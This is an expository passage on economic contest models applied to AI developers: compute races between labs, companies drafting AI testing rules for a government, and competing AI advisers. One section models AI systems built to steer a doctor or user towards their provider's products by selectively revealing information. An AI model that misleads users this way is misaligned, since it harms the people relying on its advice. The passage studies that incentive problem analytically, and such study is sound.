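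Gan's figures can be used to estimate how much a compute disadvantage might hurt a lab today. Three equal labs that each put half their compute into research take 18 months to get from automating coding to surpassing top human experts. A lab with half as much compute would take 22.1 months, because in this calibration quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. Under Gan's logit rule, that lab would still win the commercial prize 27% of the time, compared with 33% if all three labs were equal, but it would never win if the prize always went to the first lab to arrive.

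A cost advantage can also be hard to tell apart from a stronger desire to win. Baye and colleagues point out that only the ratio of the prize to the unit cost affects behaviour. Birch, with a prize of 12 and a unit cost of 2, acts exactly like a developer with a unit cost of 1 that values the contract at 6.

### The discouragement effect

If Birch's unit cost were 1 like Alder's, each would make an effort of 3 under the lottery rule, for a total of 6. Doubling Birch's cost cuts its effort to 1.33, and Alder's falls to 2.67 although its own cost hasn't changed. Under the all-pay rule, the same doubling cuts Birch's average effort from 6 to 1.5 and Alder's from 6 to 3, so the total drops from 12 to 4.5. Economists call this the discouragement effect. A weaker player tries less because it expects to lose, which lets the stronger player try less too.

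Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) argue in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests* that this familiar explanation has no robust basis in theory, at least when players choose only once. Doubling Birch's cost makes the contest unequal, but it also raises the average cost of effort. One could isolate the effect of inequality by comparing a contest with costs of 1 and 2 to one in which both players have a cost of 1.5.

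| Win rule | Total effort, costs 1 and 1 | Total effort, costs 1.5 and 1.5 | Total effort, costs 1 and 2 | Alder's chance at costs 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisier lottery (*r* = 1/2) | 3 | 2 | 2.18 | 59% |
| Lottery (*r* = 1) | 6 | 4 | 4 | 67% |
| All-pay | 12 | 8 | 4.5 | 75% |

Under the plain lottery, total effort is *V*/(*c*ᴬ + *c*ᴮ), so cost inequality does not change the total if the average cost stays the same. Inequality raises total effort slightly in the noisier contest, and it causes a large drop only under the all-pay rule.

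The effect of inequality also depends on whether effort is measured by improvement to the bid or by money spent. Under the plain lottery, each developer spends 3 million when their costs are equal, whatever the common cost is, and 2.67 million when one has twice the other's costs. Inequality therefore does discourage both when effort is measured in money. Drugov and Ryvkin know of no other widely used model, up to a change of variables, in which both players cut back together as in the standard story.

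Evidence from sport is also mixed. Studies they cite found that a superstar's presence worsened rivals' performance in golf and chess but improved it in sprinting and swimming.

Some luck in the judging gives the weaker player a reason to keep trying, so a buyer can get more total effort by keeping some luck than by removing it, though the table might suggest otherwise. With costs of 1 and 2, raising the lottery's power to 1.38 gives a total of about 5, more than the all-pay contest. *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests* (2012) proves that when two unequal players know each other's strength, a lottery with the right amount of luck always draws more effort than the all-pay rule.

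### More developers

With *n* equal developers, the lottery rule gives a total effort of *V*(*n* − 1)/(*nc*). At a unit cost of 1, total effort rises from 6 with two developers to 8 with three, while each developer's effort falls from 3 to 2.67. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the case of unequal costs. If a third developer, Cedar, joins with the same unit cost as Birch, total effort rises from 4 to 4.8. Alder raises its effort to 2.88 and wins 60% of the time. Birch cuts its effort to 0.96, and Cedar exerts the same amount. Cedar would stay out if its unit cost were 3 or more, which is the sum of the other two developers' unit costs.

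Extra rivals have less effect on total effort under the all-pay rule. Baye and colleagues show that when all the players differ in strength, only the strongest two make any effort. When several weaker players are equally matched, there are infinitely many equilibria, and total effort varies among them. If Cedar matches Birch's cost of 2, total effort is between 4.34 and 4.5. It is highest when either Birch or Cedar stays out, so a third developer adds nothing and may slightly reduce the total.

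In Gan's main version, each lab races harder when there are more labs. Each puts 11% of its compute into research when there are two labs, 50% when there are three, and the maximum of 95% when there are four. This is partly because the model assumes that the total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the number of labs, so each lab accounts for less of it as more labs join. If every new lab adds its own danger, research shares can fall.

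An incumbent may also have a head start over a newcomer, such as a better model. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) restates earlier results for two players under the all-pay rule. With a prize of 12 and unit costs of 1, a head start worth 5 units of effort gives its owner an expected payoff of 5 and the rival zero. With a head start of 12 or more, neither makes any effort, because the rival would have to spend at least the value of the prize to catch up.

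### When effort changes the prize

In the contract example, the loser's effort affects who wins but not what the contract is worth. When the two lobbyists donated to a candidate, the loser's donation also affected what winning was worth, which economists call a spillover. A losing AI developer might still have a strong model, which would limit what the winner could charge.

Betto and Thomas found that spillovers can leave the player with higher costs better off. In their example, player 1 pays *s*² for an effort of *s* and player 2 pays *s*. Neither ever goes above 0.9, so player 1 always pays less for the same positive effort. The prize is worth

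0.4 + 1/(1 + *e*^(*λ*(2*y* − 1)))

to the winner, where *y* is the loser's effort and *λ* sets the size of the spillover. At *λ* = 0 the prize is always 0.9, and player 1 expects 0.09 while player 2 expects nothing. Player 1's advantage shrinks as *λ* grows and disappears at about 1.489. Above that, player 2 has the positive payoff and player 1 gets zero.

This happens because, beyond an effort of 1/2, a little more effort costs player 1 more than player 2, even though player 1's total cost is still lower. Player 2 therefore chooses high efforts relatively often. These damage the prize most, so player 1 has less reason to compete. If both players had costs of *s*², each would have an expected payoff of zero, so either would gain by committing to the more expensive technology.

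When both players value the prize equally, this reversal can happen only if a rival's effort reduces that value at some effort levels and one player's costs are not a fixed multiple of the other's. It could not happen to Alder and Birch with constant unit costs of 1 and 2.

### Levelling the contest

Suppose a government wants a better system from the tender and considers moving subsidised compute from Alder to Birch until both have a unit cost of 1.5. It will use only the winning system, so it cares about the winner's effort rather than the total. Under the all-pay rule, the transfer raises the winner's average effort from 3.5 to 5.33. Under the lottery rule, it lowers that average from 2.22 to 2, because Alder makes less effort than before and Birch wins more often while still making less effort than Alder used to.

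Recommending the transfer on the basis of the all-pay rule alone would be a mistake if the judging involved as much luck as a lottery. Some other ways of helping the weaker side depend less on the rule. Goel and Goyal find that, in contests that can end in a tie, breaking ties in favour of the weaker player raises both players' efforts under a range of rules based on either the ratio or the gap. But their result assumes enough luck for an equilibrium in fixed efforts, so it does not cover the all-pay contest.

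## Modelling a decision-maker who chooses between developers' proposals

In the contract examples, everyone agreed on what made one bid better than another, but developers and decision-makers often disagree about which proposal is better. Suppose a government is about to adopt a rule on how AI developers must test new models before release. Alder wants a stricter rule than the government does, and Birch wants a looser one. Each can submit a complete draft rule. A careful draft takes staff and research, which the developer pays for even if the government adopts the other draft.

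*Competitive Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2015) introduced a model of this kind of contest, and *Productive Policy Competition and Asymmetric Extremism* (Hirsch, 2025) solved it for rivals of unequal strength. Both were written with legislatures and government agencies in mind. Treating the players as AI companies is an interpretation, and it fits better when the decision-maker is choosing between rules than between products.

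### Position, quality and score

A proposal in this model has two parts. Its position, *y*, is a point on a line, here the strictness of the rule. Its quality, *q*, covers whatever makes a rule of a given strictness work better, such as clear definitions or tests that detect the dangers they are supposed to detect. The position a player likes best is its ideal point. The decision-maker's ideal point is 0, and the two developers have theirs on opposite sides of it. If the decision-maker adopts a proposal, player *i* gets a utility of

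*λq* − (*y* − *x*ᵢ)²

where *x*ᵢ is the player's ideal point and *λ* is the weight that all players give to quality. Because the distance is squared, a rule two units from a player's ideal point is four times as bad for that player as a rule one unit away.

Each unit of quality costs developer *i* an amount *a*ᵢ, whether it wins or loses. Its behaviour depends on the weighted cost, *α*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ/*λ*, which compares the cost of quality with its value. Hirsch assumes that this is above 1 for both developers, so neither would produce quality for the value of the quality alone. Winning carries no separate prize, so a developer wants to win only because it prefers its own rule to its rival's.

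A proposal's score is the decision-maker's utility from it, *λq* − *y*², and the decision-maker adopts the proposal with the higher score. All the examples below use *λ* = 1. A rule at position 1 with quality 1.5 and a rule at position 0 with quality 0.5 then both score 0.5, so a developer can make up for an unwelcome position with extra quality. To reach a score of *s* at position *y*, it must spend *α*(*s* + *y*²) on quality.

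### A developer without a rival

Suppose that only Alder can draft a rule, and that its ideal point is 1 and its weighted cost is 2. Without Alder's help, the government can adopt a rule at its own ideal point with no quality, which has a score of zero. Alder has no reason to offer a higher score, since each extra unit of score costs it 2 and is worth only 1 to it.

At a score of zero, a rule at position *y* costs Alder 2*y*² and is worth 2*y* more to it than a rule at 0. The benefit exceeds the cost by the most at *y* = 0.5, so Alder chooses that position. It supplies a quality of 0.25 at a cost of 0.5, and its payoff is −0.5, compared with −1 if it had drafted nothing. In general, a lone developer chooses *x*/*α*, its ideal point divided by its weighted cost.

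The government gets a better-made rule but is no better off, because the extra quality exactly offsets the unwelcome strictness. Hirsch and Shotts (2015), in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, call this informal agenda power. Alder has no formal right to set the agenda, but the government can get the extra quality only by accepting the strictness that comes with it.

### Why the developers randomize

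Birch now drafts a rule too, with an ideal point of −1 and the same weighted cost of 2. If both made the proposals they would make alone, at 0.5 and −0.5, their scores would tie at zero. Alder could break the tie by adding 0.01 of quality at a cost of 0.02. Alder values its own rule 2 more than Birch's, so turning an even chance into a certain win is worth about 1. Birch has the same incentive, so they would keep outbidding each other until one dropped out, as in the all-pay contest. No pair of fixed proposals is therefore an equilibrium.

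The equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each developer draws a score at random, and the best position then follows from the score. Suppose Alder offers a score of *s*, and let *F*ᴮ be the chance that Birch's score is lower. A more distant position costs Alder *αy*² for certain, but Alder gets the benefit, 2*xy*, only if it wins. It therefore maximises 2*xyF*ᴮ − *αy*², which gives

*y* = *F*ᴮ × *x*/*α*.

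This is the lone developer's position multiplied by the chance of winning. A developer that is confident of winning asks for more and invests in the extra quality needed to get it. *Competitive Policy Entrepreneurship* (Hirsch and Shotts 2013), the working paper that preceded the 2015 article, points out that the developer's choice of position doesn't depend on which positions the rival takes, only on how likely the rival's score is to be lower.

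The probabilities come from the requirement that each developer be indifferent between all the scores it might offer. Raising the score by a small amount costs Alder *α*ᴬ per unit, but with probability *F*ᴮ it wins and enjoys the extra quality itself, so the net cost is *α*ᴬ − *F*ᴮ. In return, Alder beats those Birch proposals that would have been just ahead, and each time the rule moves from Birch's position to Alder's. With *f*ᴮ for the density of Birch's scores at *s*, Alder is indifferent when

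*α*ᴬ − *F*ᴮ = *f*ᴮ × 2*x*ᴬ × (distance between the two positions).

Birch's condition is the same with the letters exchanged, and *x* now standing for the distance of a developer's ideal point from 0. The distance between the two positions appears in both conditions, so it can be eliminated. Adding up the result from *s* to the highest score, which is the same for both, gives

*x*ᴬ ln[(*α*ᴬ − *F*ᴮ)/(*α*ᴬ − 1)] = *x*ᴮ ln[(*α*ᴮ − *F*ᴬ)/(*α*ᴮ − 1)].

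Hirsch calls each side of this equation a developer's engagement. It measures how willing the developer is to raise its score until it is certain to win.

### The equilibrium

Hirsch's Proposition 1 describes the only equilibrium. The developer with the higher value of *x* ln[*α*/(*α* − 1)] always drafts a rule, and its score is always above zero. The other sometimes drafts nothing. If 1 stands for the developer that is always active and 2 for its rival, the rival stays out with probability

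*α*₁ − (*α*₁ − 1) × [*α*₂/(*α*₂ − 1)]^(*x*₂/*x*₁).

The proposition also gives the distribution of positions. The chance that developer *i* takes a position within *δ* of the decision-maker's ideal point, counting a developer that stays out as being at 0, is

*α*ⱼ − (*α*ⱼ − 1) × [(*x*ᵢ − *δ*)/(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ/*α*ᵢ)]^(*x*ᵢ/*x*ⱼ)

where *j* is the rival, for any *δ* in the range of positions that *i* uses. More distant positions come with higher scores as well as more quality, so the government prefers a developer's more extreme proposals to its milder ones.

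If the developers are equally strong, both always take part and each wins half the time. With distances of 1 and weighted costs of 2, the government's average payoff is 0.349, compared with zero when there is only one developer. But each developer gets −1.27, which is worse than the −1 it would get if both left the government to write its own rule.

### A more extreme developer

Suppose Alder's ideal point is now 2, Birch's is still −1, and both weighted costs are 2. The engagement equation becomes

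2 − *F*ᴬ = (2 − *F*ᴮ)².

Alder is always active, so at a score of zero *F*ᴬ is 0 and *F*ᴮ is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. Birch therefore drafts nothing about 59% of the time.

If Alder's score is higher than a fraction *p* of the scores Alder might draw, the equation gives a probability of 2 − √(2 − *p*) that Birch's score is lower. Averaging this over all values of *p* from 0 to 1 gives Alder's overall probability of winning, which is 2 − (2/3)(2√2 − 1), or about 0.781.

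The positions are just as lopsided. Alder's position is *F*ᴮ × 2/2, which ranges from 0.59 to 1, while Birch's ranges from 0 to 0.5. Alder's mildest proposal is therefore further from what the government wants than Birch's most extreme one, yet the government usually adopts Alder's. On average, the adopted rule is 0.55 units stricter than the government's ideal point.

Alder's distance from the government gives it a stronger motive than the more moderate developer has, even though the government agrees with Alder less. Each step in Alder's direction is worth twice as much to it as it would be if its ideal point were 1, so Alder is willing to devote more resources to quality. Its extreme ideal point does not directly count against it, because the government judges the rule Alder proposes, not the rule Alder would like best.

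The advantage in this example does not depend on the rule being strict. If Alder wanted a looser rule and Birch a stricter one, the average rule would be 0.55 units too loose for the government, but the government would still judge itself better off because the rule would be better made. Whether the public would be safer depends on how well the government's ideal point reflects the danger, and the model takes that point as given.

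### A cheaper developer

Now put both developers at a distance of 1, and let Alder have a weighted cost of 1.5 while Birch's stays at 2. The equation simplifies to

*F*ᴮ = (1 + *F*ᴬ)/2.

At a score of zero, *F*ᴮ is 1/2, so Birch stays out half the time. Averaged over Alder's scores, *F*ᴮ is 3/4, so Alder wins 75% of the time. Alder's positions range from 0.33 to 0.67 and Birch's from 0 to 0.5. The average rule is 0.31 units stricter than the government wants, even though the two developers' ideal points are equally far from the government's.

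A cost advantage thus produces the same pattern as a more extreme ideal point. The stronger developer is always active, takes more distant positions, offers higher quality and wins more often. Hirsch concludes that one can't simply infer political actors' preferences from their proposals. An AI company that keeps submitting unusually strict or loose draft rules may hold strong views, or it may just have a good policy team. He also doubts that anyone can distribute resources for policy development neutrally. If a government lent Alder some technical staff, Alder would draft better rules, but it would use part of the improvement to pull the outcome towards its own ideal point, and Birch would be worse off.

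When one developer is more extreme and the other has a lower weighted cost, the developer that always drafts a rule may win less often than its rival, as Hirsch and Shotts noticed in 2013. Suppose Alder's ideal point is 3.5 and its weighted cost is 2, while Birch's ideal point is at a distance of 1 and its weighted cost is 1.1. Alder always drafts a rule and Birch stays out 1.6% of the time, but Birch wins 62% of the time.

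### Why the government can gain from the imbalance

In the first example, Birch stayed out most of the time and Alder usually won. The government's average payoff rises from 0.349 to 0.670 when Alder's ideal point moves from 1 to 2, and to 0.483 when Alder's weighted cost falls from 2 to 1.5 instead. In an all-pay contest, by contrast, discouraging one competitor in this way would leave the decision-maker worse off than an even contest.

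In the all-pay contest, a stronger Alder competes exactly as before, so nothing offsets Birch's withdrawal. In Hirsch's model, if Birch drafts rules less often, Alder is more likely to win at any given score and therefore takes a more distant position. This makes losing worse for Birch and gives it a reason to compete more often. Birch is willing to stay out as often as it does only if Alder's proposals also have higher scores, which make them harder to beat. In the first example, the highest score either developer offers rises from 0.77 to 1.50.

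This argument holds only if developers can choose their positions and a loser cares which rule the winner has written. Hirsch tested this by removing one condition at a time. His formulas give the following average payoffs for the decision-maker when both weighted costs are 2.

| Version of the model | Both at distance 1 | Alder at distance 2, Birch at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.349 | 0.670 |
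| Positions fixed at 0.5 on either side | 0.591 | 0.467 |
| Fixed payoff for losing | 0.212 | 0.155 |

In the version with fixed positions, each developer chooses only its quality, and the government has to take one of the two proposals. Birch still withdraws when Alder becomes more extreme, but Alder can't respond by taking a more distant position, so Birch has no reason to return. In the last version, a losing developer gets the same payoff whatever the winner proposes. Alder does take more distant positions when Birch withdraws, but this no longer affects Birch's payoff from losing, and Birch stays out 87% of the time. Hirsch proves that in both of these versions the decision-maker is always worse off when one of two equal developers becomes more extreme or more capable.

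For the full model, Hirsch proves that a small increase in one developer's extremism or skill helps the decision-maker if the two developers start out equal. He also proves that the decision-maker's payoff grows without limit as one developer's ideal point moves further away. The second result shouldn't be taken literally, because it depends on a developer with an unlimited budget whose dislike of a rule grows with the square of the rule's distance from its ideal point. When Hirsch made the dislike proportional to distance and let each further unit of quality cost more than the last, the decision-maker was worse off if one developer became slightly more extreme than a fairly moderate rival, but still better off if it became much more extreme.

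The gain also depends on where the imbalance comes from. If Alder stays at 1 and Birch moves from −1 to −0.5, Alder is again twice as far from the government as Birch. Birch stays out 59% of the time and Alder wins 78%, as before, but the government's payoff falls from 0.349 to 0.168. The same imbalance can therefore help or hurt the government, depending on whether the strong developer became stronger or the weak one became weaker.

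As with the discouragement effect, one can isolate the effect of inequality by keeping the average fixed. Two developers at a distance of 1.5 would give the government 0.785, more than the 0.670 it gets from developers at 2 and 1. With both at a distance of 1, weighted costs of 1.75 each would give it 0.486, almost the same as the 0.483 it gets from costs of 1.5 and 2. In these examples, the government benefits from having a more motivated or more capable developer, but the inequality itself harms it, substantially when the developers differ in distance and slightly when they differ in weighted costs.

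A rival that hardly ever submits anything can still raise the government's payoff. If both developers are at a distance of 1 and Birch's weighted cost is 2, the government's payoff approaches 0.727 as Alder's weighted cost falls towards 1, compared with zero if Birch didn't exist. Birch almost never drafts a rule in that limit, so an observer who saw only Alder's drafts could easily mistake the contest for a monopoly.

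### Adding players with a veto

Governments often need the consent of others, such as a second chamber or a coalition partner. *Veto Players and Policy Development* (Hirsch and Shotts, 2025) adds two veto players, one on each side of the decision-maker, who can block the decision-maker's choice but can't draft rules or choose between them. If either objects, the existing rule stays in force. The existing rule has no quality, and its position can be anywhere between the two veto players' ideal points.

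A developer now has to satisfy the veto player on the opposite side, who dislikes the change more than the decision-maker does. If the developer has no active rival, it chooses the position

*x*/*α* + (1 − 1/*α*)*v*

where *v* is that veto player's ideal point. This is a weighted average of what the two of them want. If the existing rule is already closer to the developer than this, the developer leaves it alone.

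In one example, the developers Alder and Birch have ideal points of 1 and −1 and weighted costs of 3, and the veto players are at 0.6 and −0.6. Without the veto players, the government would get an average payoff of 0.136. With them, Alder's target is 1/3 − 0.4, or about −0.07, and Birch's is about 0.07. The result depends on the existing rule.

| Position of the existing rule | What happens | Government's payoff |
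| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Neither developer drafts anything | 0 |
| −0.1 | Alder proposes −0.07, with little quality | 0.03 |
| −0.6 | Alder proposes −0.07, with much more quality | 0.28 |

In the last row, the existing rule is exactly what the looser veto player wants. To win that player's consent, Alder must supply quality of 0.284, and the government, which is much closer to Alder's position, gains almost all of it. Birch drafts nothing because beating Alder's rule would take too much effort. The veto players more than double the government's payoff in this case, even though only one developer drafts a rule.

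Hirsch and Shotts find the same pattern more generally, partly by proof and partly by computation. Moderate veto players weaken competition between developers, which harms the decision-maker. Very extreme veto players can stop policy development. Those in between can help, but only if the existing rule is far enough from what the decision-maker wants that one developer is strongly motivated to replace it. When the weighted cost is above about 3.68, very extreme veto players are harmful whatever the existing rule is.

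Their earlier paper on vetoes models a single developer and a single veto player. In that model, a veto player on the developer's side never helps the decision-maker, because it only protects existing rules that the developer already likes. A veto player on the opposite side can help if the developer is good enough at producing quality or unhappy enough with the existing rule.

The paper uses the model to explain changes in the United States Senate, where 41 of the 100 members can block most major bills. From the 1970s onwards, as the pivotal senators' positions grew further apart, the Senate went from both parties drafting serious proposals to one party drafting and the other obstructing, and then to gridlock. This sequence is consistent with the model, but it isn't a strong test, because many other things changed in the Senate over the same decades.

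### Do losers live under the winner's proposal?

If the government adopts Alder's safety rule over Birch's, Birch still has to obey it, so the rule's details matter to Birch as much as the fact that it lost. This makes a rule that binds the whole industry the best case for applying the model to AI.

The case is different for a public buyer, such as a ministry choosing between two AI systems. Here the position is how readily the system refuses an official's request. Birch may have a view on this, but if the ministry buys Alder's system, Birch mostly cares that it didn't get the money. This is close to the version with a fixed payoff for losing, in which an imbalance harms the decision-maker. The contract is also valuable in itself, whereas the developers in Hirsch's model gain only a rule they prefer by winning.

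Positions may be hard to change in a tender, too, because a developer that can redraft a rule in a week may not be able to retrain a model for each customer. If each company has to offer its existing product, the version with fixed positions applies, and the buyer is again worse off when one of two equal rivals pulls ahead. A ministry therefore shouldn't rely on the full model to rule out harm from a dominant supplier.

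A public buyer such as a ministry can also usually pay developers for their work and commit in advance to how it will choose, by publishing its criteria. In the 2013 paper, Hirsch and Shotts assume that the decision-maker can do neither. A ministry might announce that it will reject any system outside a certain range of positions, however good it is. The government in the model couldn't make this threat credible, because once it has the drafts, it always takes the one with the highest score.

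### Does everybody value quality?

The developers probably don't always value the quality of each other's proposals. If Birch wants a loose testing rule and the government adopts a strict one, Birch might prefer the strict rule to be badly drafted, because it would be easier to get around. Hirsch gives the example of abortion policy, where opponents of abortion would see wide coverage and low cost as faults, while supporters would see them as signs of a well-made policy.

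The model requires each developer to agree with the decision-maker about quality, but developers need not agree with each other. The appendix to the 2015 article includes a general version in which Hirsch and Shotts let each developer put a lower value on the quality of its rival's proposals. According to Hirsch, this disagreement makes polarisation more beneficial to the decision-maker, because developers that dislike each other's quality compete harder to avoid losing. He conjectures that it also increases the benefit from unequal developers. With veto players, each developer must also agree about quality with the veto player on the opposite side, or it has nothing to offer in return for that player's consent.

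A more serious problem with applying the model to AI rules is that it assumes the government observes the quality of each draft exactly. A real government may find it hard to tell a test that detects dangerous behaviour from one that only looks rigorous, especially if the developers know far more about their systems than its staff do. Developers would then have a reason to invest in the appearance of quality, and a high apparent score would not guarantee that the government was better off.

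The model also assumes that quality is specific to one proposal and can't be transferred to another. The 2013 paper gives the example that knowing how to design a good school voucher programme doesn't help anyone improve public schools. AI safety work is often easier to transfer. If Alder develops a reliable test for whether an AI model can help someone build a weapon, the government could require that test in a strict rule or a loose one. It could adopt the test without the rest of Alder's draft, and Alder would have less reason to develop the test if it expected this. The model fits better when the work is tied to one approach, such as the detailed design of a licensing system that would be useless under a rule based on voluntary reporting.

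### Who is on the other side?

The results above require developers on opposite sides of the decision-maker. Two AI companies that both want a looser rule than the government does are on the same side, even if they compete for customers. The opposition might then come from a public interest group that wants a stricter rule. Hirsch mentions that poorly funded groups like this often face well-resourced businesses when agencies write rules. If the group cares as much as the company but has a higher cost of producing quality, the second worked example applies. With weighted costs of 2 for the group and 1.5 for the company, the group submits a draft only half the time and wins a quarter of the contests.

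Giving such a group the same weighted cost as the company, 1.5, would raise the government's payoff from 0.483 to 0.729 and bring the average rule back to the government's ideal point. Levelling the contest this way helps the decision-maker because it strengthens the weaker side without raising the other side's cost. Equalising the costs by raising the company's from 1.5 to 2 would instead lower the government's payoff to 0.349.

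All this assumes that the two sides compete by improving their own drafts. Companies can also spend money on advertising, on lobbying that does not improve a rule's quality, or on damaging a rival's proposal. Hirsch and Shotts studied such sabotage in 2015 and found that developers would not use it unless it was much cheaper than producing quality, but they did not solve the case where it is. Hirsch adds that a developer may even want to sabotage a rule after the government adopts it, if the rule's success would give its rival more influence over later rules.

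## Modelling users who choose between AI providers with differing aims

The government in the policy contest could see exactly how good each draft was. A user who asks an AI system for advice is usually worse placed, because the system has information the user lacks, and its provider may want the user to buy a certain product or vote a certain way. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition can protect such a user when every available AI serves its provider's aims. They show that it can if the providers' aims differ in ways that cancel out.

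### A doctor advised by drug companies

One example is a doctor who consults medical AIs sponsored by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get the right treatment, but also wants the doctor to prescribe its own drugs.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the maker of drug A owns Alder and the maker of drug B owns Birch. Of the doctor's patients, 40% need A and 60% need B, and only the AIs can tell which. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 otherwise. Each company also gets 1 when the patient receives the right drug, plus 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug.

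| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor | Alder | Birch | Average of Alder and Birch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Neither company is a trustworthy adviser, because Alder wants every patient on A and Birch wants every patient on B. But the average of their payoffs is always the doctor's payoff plus 1. Every prescription is a sale for exactly one of them, so sales add the same amount to the average whatever the doctor prescribes.

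Suppose first that Alder has the only AI. Without any advice, the doctor would prescribe B to everybody and be right 60% of the time. Alder does best by recommending A for all patients who need it and for two thirds of those who don't. The doctor knows that Alder does this, but a patient for whom Alder recommends A still has an even chance of needing it, so the doctor may as well follow the advice. She now prescribes A to 80% of her patients and is still right only 60% of the time.

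In Bayesian persuasion, an informed party commits to a policy for revealing what it knows, and another party, who knows the policy, draws the correct conclusions and acts. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) examines how much a user can gain from a single misaligned AI in such a game. The user has to guess a series of yes-or-no facts, and the AI's objective is to get as many "yes" guesses as possible. The user does no better than without the AI if the facts are independent of each other. If they are correlated, the user can gain, but never more than 50%, and the best case constructed in the paper gives a gain of 26%.

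Suppose Birch now competes too, and the companies have settled on policies that leave the doctor right 60% of the time. Their payoffs then add up to 3.2 per patient, however they divide the sales. If either company released an AI that told the doctor which drug each patient needs, she would follow it, and Alder would get 1.8 and Birch 2.2. Those payoffs add up to 4, so at least one company must be getting less than it would by being honest. That company would gain by switching, so the original policies were not an equilibrium. Under Alder's earlier policy, for example, Birch gets only 1 and would more than double its payoff by being honest. The same argument rules out an equilibrium with any accuracy below 100%.

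The doctor benefits because the companies react to each other, not simply because she hears two opinions. If both companies designed their AIs as though the other did not exist, Alder would use its old policy, Birch would reveal nothing, and the doctor would stay at 60%. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who each ignore the other. The judge's payoff is 5/3, the same as if she convicted everyone, whereas a fully informed verdict would give her 2.

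### The weighted-average condition

In the general model, each provider commits to a rule for how its AI will respond at every point in a conversation, which represents training a model and releasing it with fixed weights. The user learns how the AIs behave, consults them about a particular case, and then acts. Each provider's payoff depends only on the user's action and the facts of the case, so a provider does not care whether the user consulted its own AI or a rival's.

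The condition, which the paper calls approximate market alignment, is that some weighted average of the providers' utilities is close to the user's utility *u*. There must be weights *w*ᵢ that are not negative and add up to 1, and a constant *k*, such that

|*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *k* − *u*| ≤ *ε*

for every action and every state of the world. Mathematicians call the set of all such weighted averages the convex hull of the providers' utilities. In the doctor's case, weights of 1/2 and a constant of −1 satisfy the condition with an error *ε* of zero.

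The proof follows the same steps as the example. In an equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the policy that a fully aligned AI would use. The average of the payoffs after each provider's own switch, with the weights *w*ᵢ, therefore can't be higher than the average before. Apart from the constant, which cancels, each average is within *ε* of the user's utility, so her equilibrium utility is at most 2*ε* below what a fully aligned AI would give her. The argument holds only if the user ends up acting the same way whichever provider switches, since otherwise the averages would mix different outcomes.

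Nobody has to know the weights, which appear only in the proof, and they don't have to be equal. If a sale were worth 2 to Alder but only 1 to Birch, weights of 1/3 and 2/3 would cancel the biases exactly. Since a weight can be zero, adding a badly misaligned provider does not weaken the guarantee.

### When a company is missing or the bias is shared

Shared bias harms the doctor as much as Birch's absence, which left the doctor right 60% of the time. Suppose Birch's owner buys a stake in drug A and sells its interest in B, so that both companies now gain 2 from each sale of A. Every weighted average of their utilities is then biased towards A. It is an equilibrium for Alder to use its old policy and for Birch to reveal nothing, because both companies already get their best outcome. Adding a hundred more providers with the same bias would not help the doctor.

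A missing company does less damage if the remaining ones still oppose each other. Suppose 40% of patients need A, 40% need B and 20% need a third drug, C, whose maker has no AI. The smallest possible *ε* is now 1/2, so the theorem guarantees the doctor nothing. But if she chooses a single AI to rely on, she ends up fully informed. Whenever Alder steers some of the C patients to A, Birch can win the doctor over with a slightly more honest policy that steers the rest of them to B, and this undercutting continues until no patients are steered. The condition is therefore sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. It can't simply be dropped, however, because the conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* reports simulations in which competition did not always help the user once the condition failed.

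### What the user has to be like

Collina and colleagues prove versions of the result for three kinds of user.

The first user consults every AI and makes the best use of what they say. Her payoff is within 2*ε* of what she would get with an aligned AI, if an aligned AI could lead her to the best action given everything that she and the AIs know. This condition holds, for instance, if an AI can pass on all its information.

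The second user does not strategise. In each round of conversation, she honestly reports how good she expects each action to be. At the end she chooses by a logit formula, which makes better actions more likely but not certain. With two possible actions and a formula that fairly strongly favours the better one, this randomness might lower her payoff by at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The result also requires that her information and the AI's be substitutes, which roughly means that each is less useful to somebody who already has the other. The conversation must be long enough for her and an honest AI to reach agreement. By the paper's formulas, bringing the bound on her estimation error down to 0.1, with two actions and a 1% chance of failure, takes about 600 trillion rounds. So the theorem shows that an unsophisticated user can do well in principle, but it guarantees little for conversations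 of a normal length.

The third user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best on average, as a hospital might after a trial period. She again gets within 2*ε* of the aligned benchmark, this time without any assumption about information. Any provider that switched to the aligned policy would be sure to win her business, so the outcome is the same whichever provider switches.

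### The experiments

The theorems are only useful if a weighted average of real AI systems comes close to what a user wants. Collina and colleagues first tested this with 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. To represent the user, they told GPT-4.1-mini to judge each scenario like an everyday person with common sense. They had another model rephrase that instruction 100 times to create 100 slightly different AIs. In a second test, the user's utility was the average human rating of each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the AIs were again 100 versions of one prompt.

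With all 100 AIs available, the best weighted combination had an average squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI on ETHICS and about 75% lower on MovieLens. On average, the combinations gave weight to only 18 of the AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. A plain average did poorly, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. The pattern held when the AIs had more distinct characters, such as a utilitarian, a legal analyst or a fan of action films.

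Another experiment used OpinionQA, a set of American opinion surveys with answers from people and nine language models. For random samples of 50 respondents, combinations of models again matched individual people better than the best single model did.

These tests show that good combinations exist, but the conditions were favourable. The ETHICS user and its 100 advisers were all the same model with different prompts. The theorem also limits the worst error over all actions and states, while the tests measured average errors, which can be much smaller.

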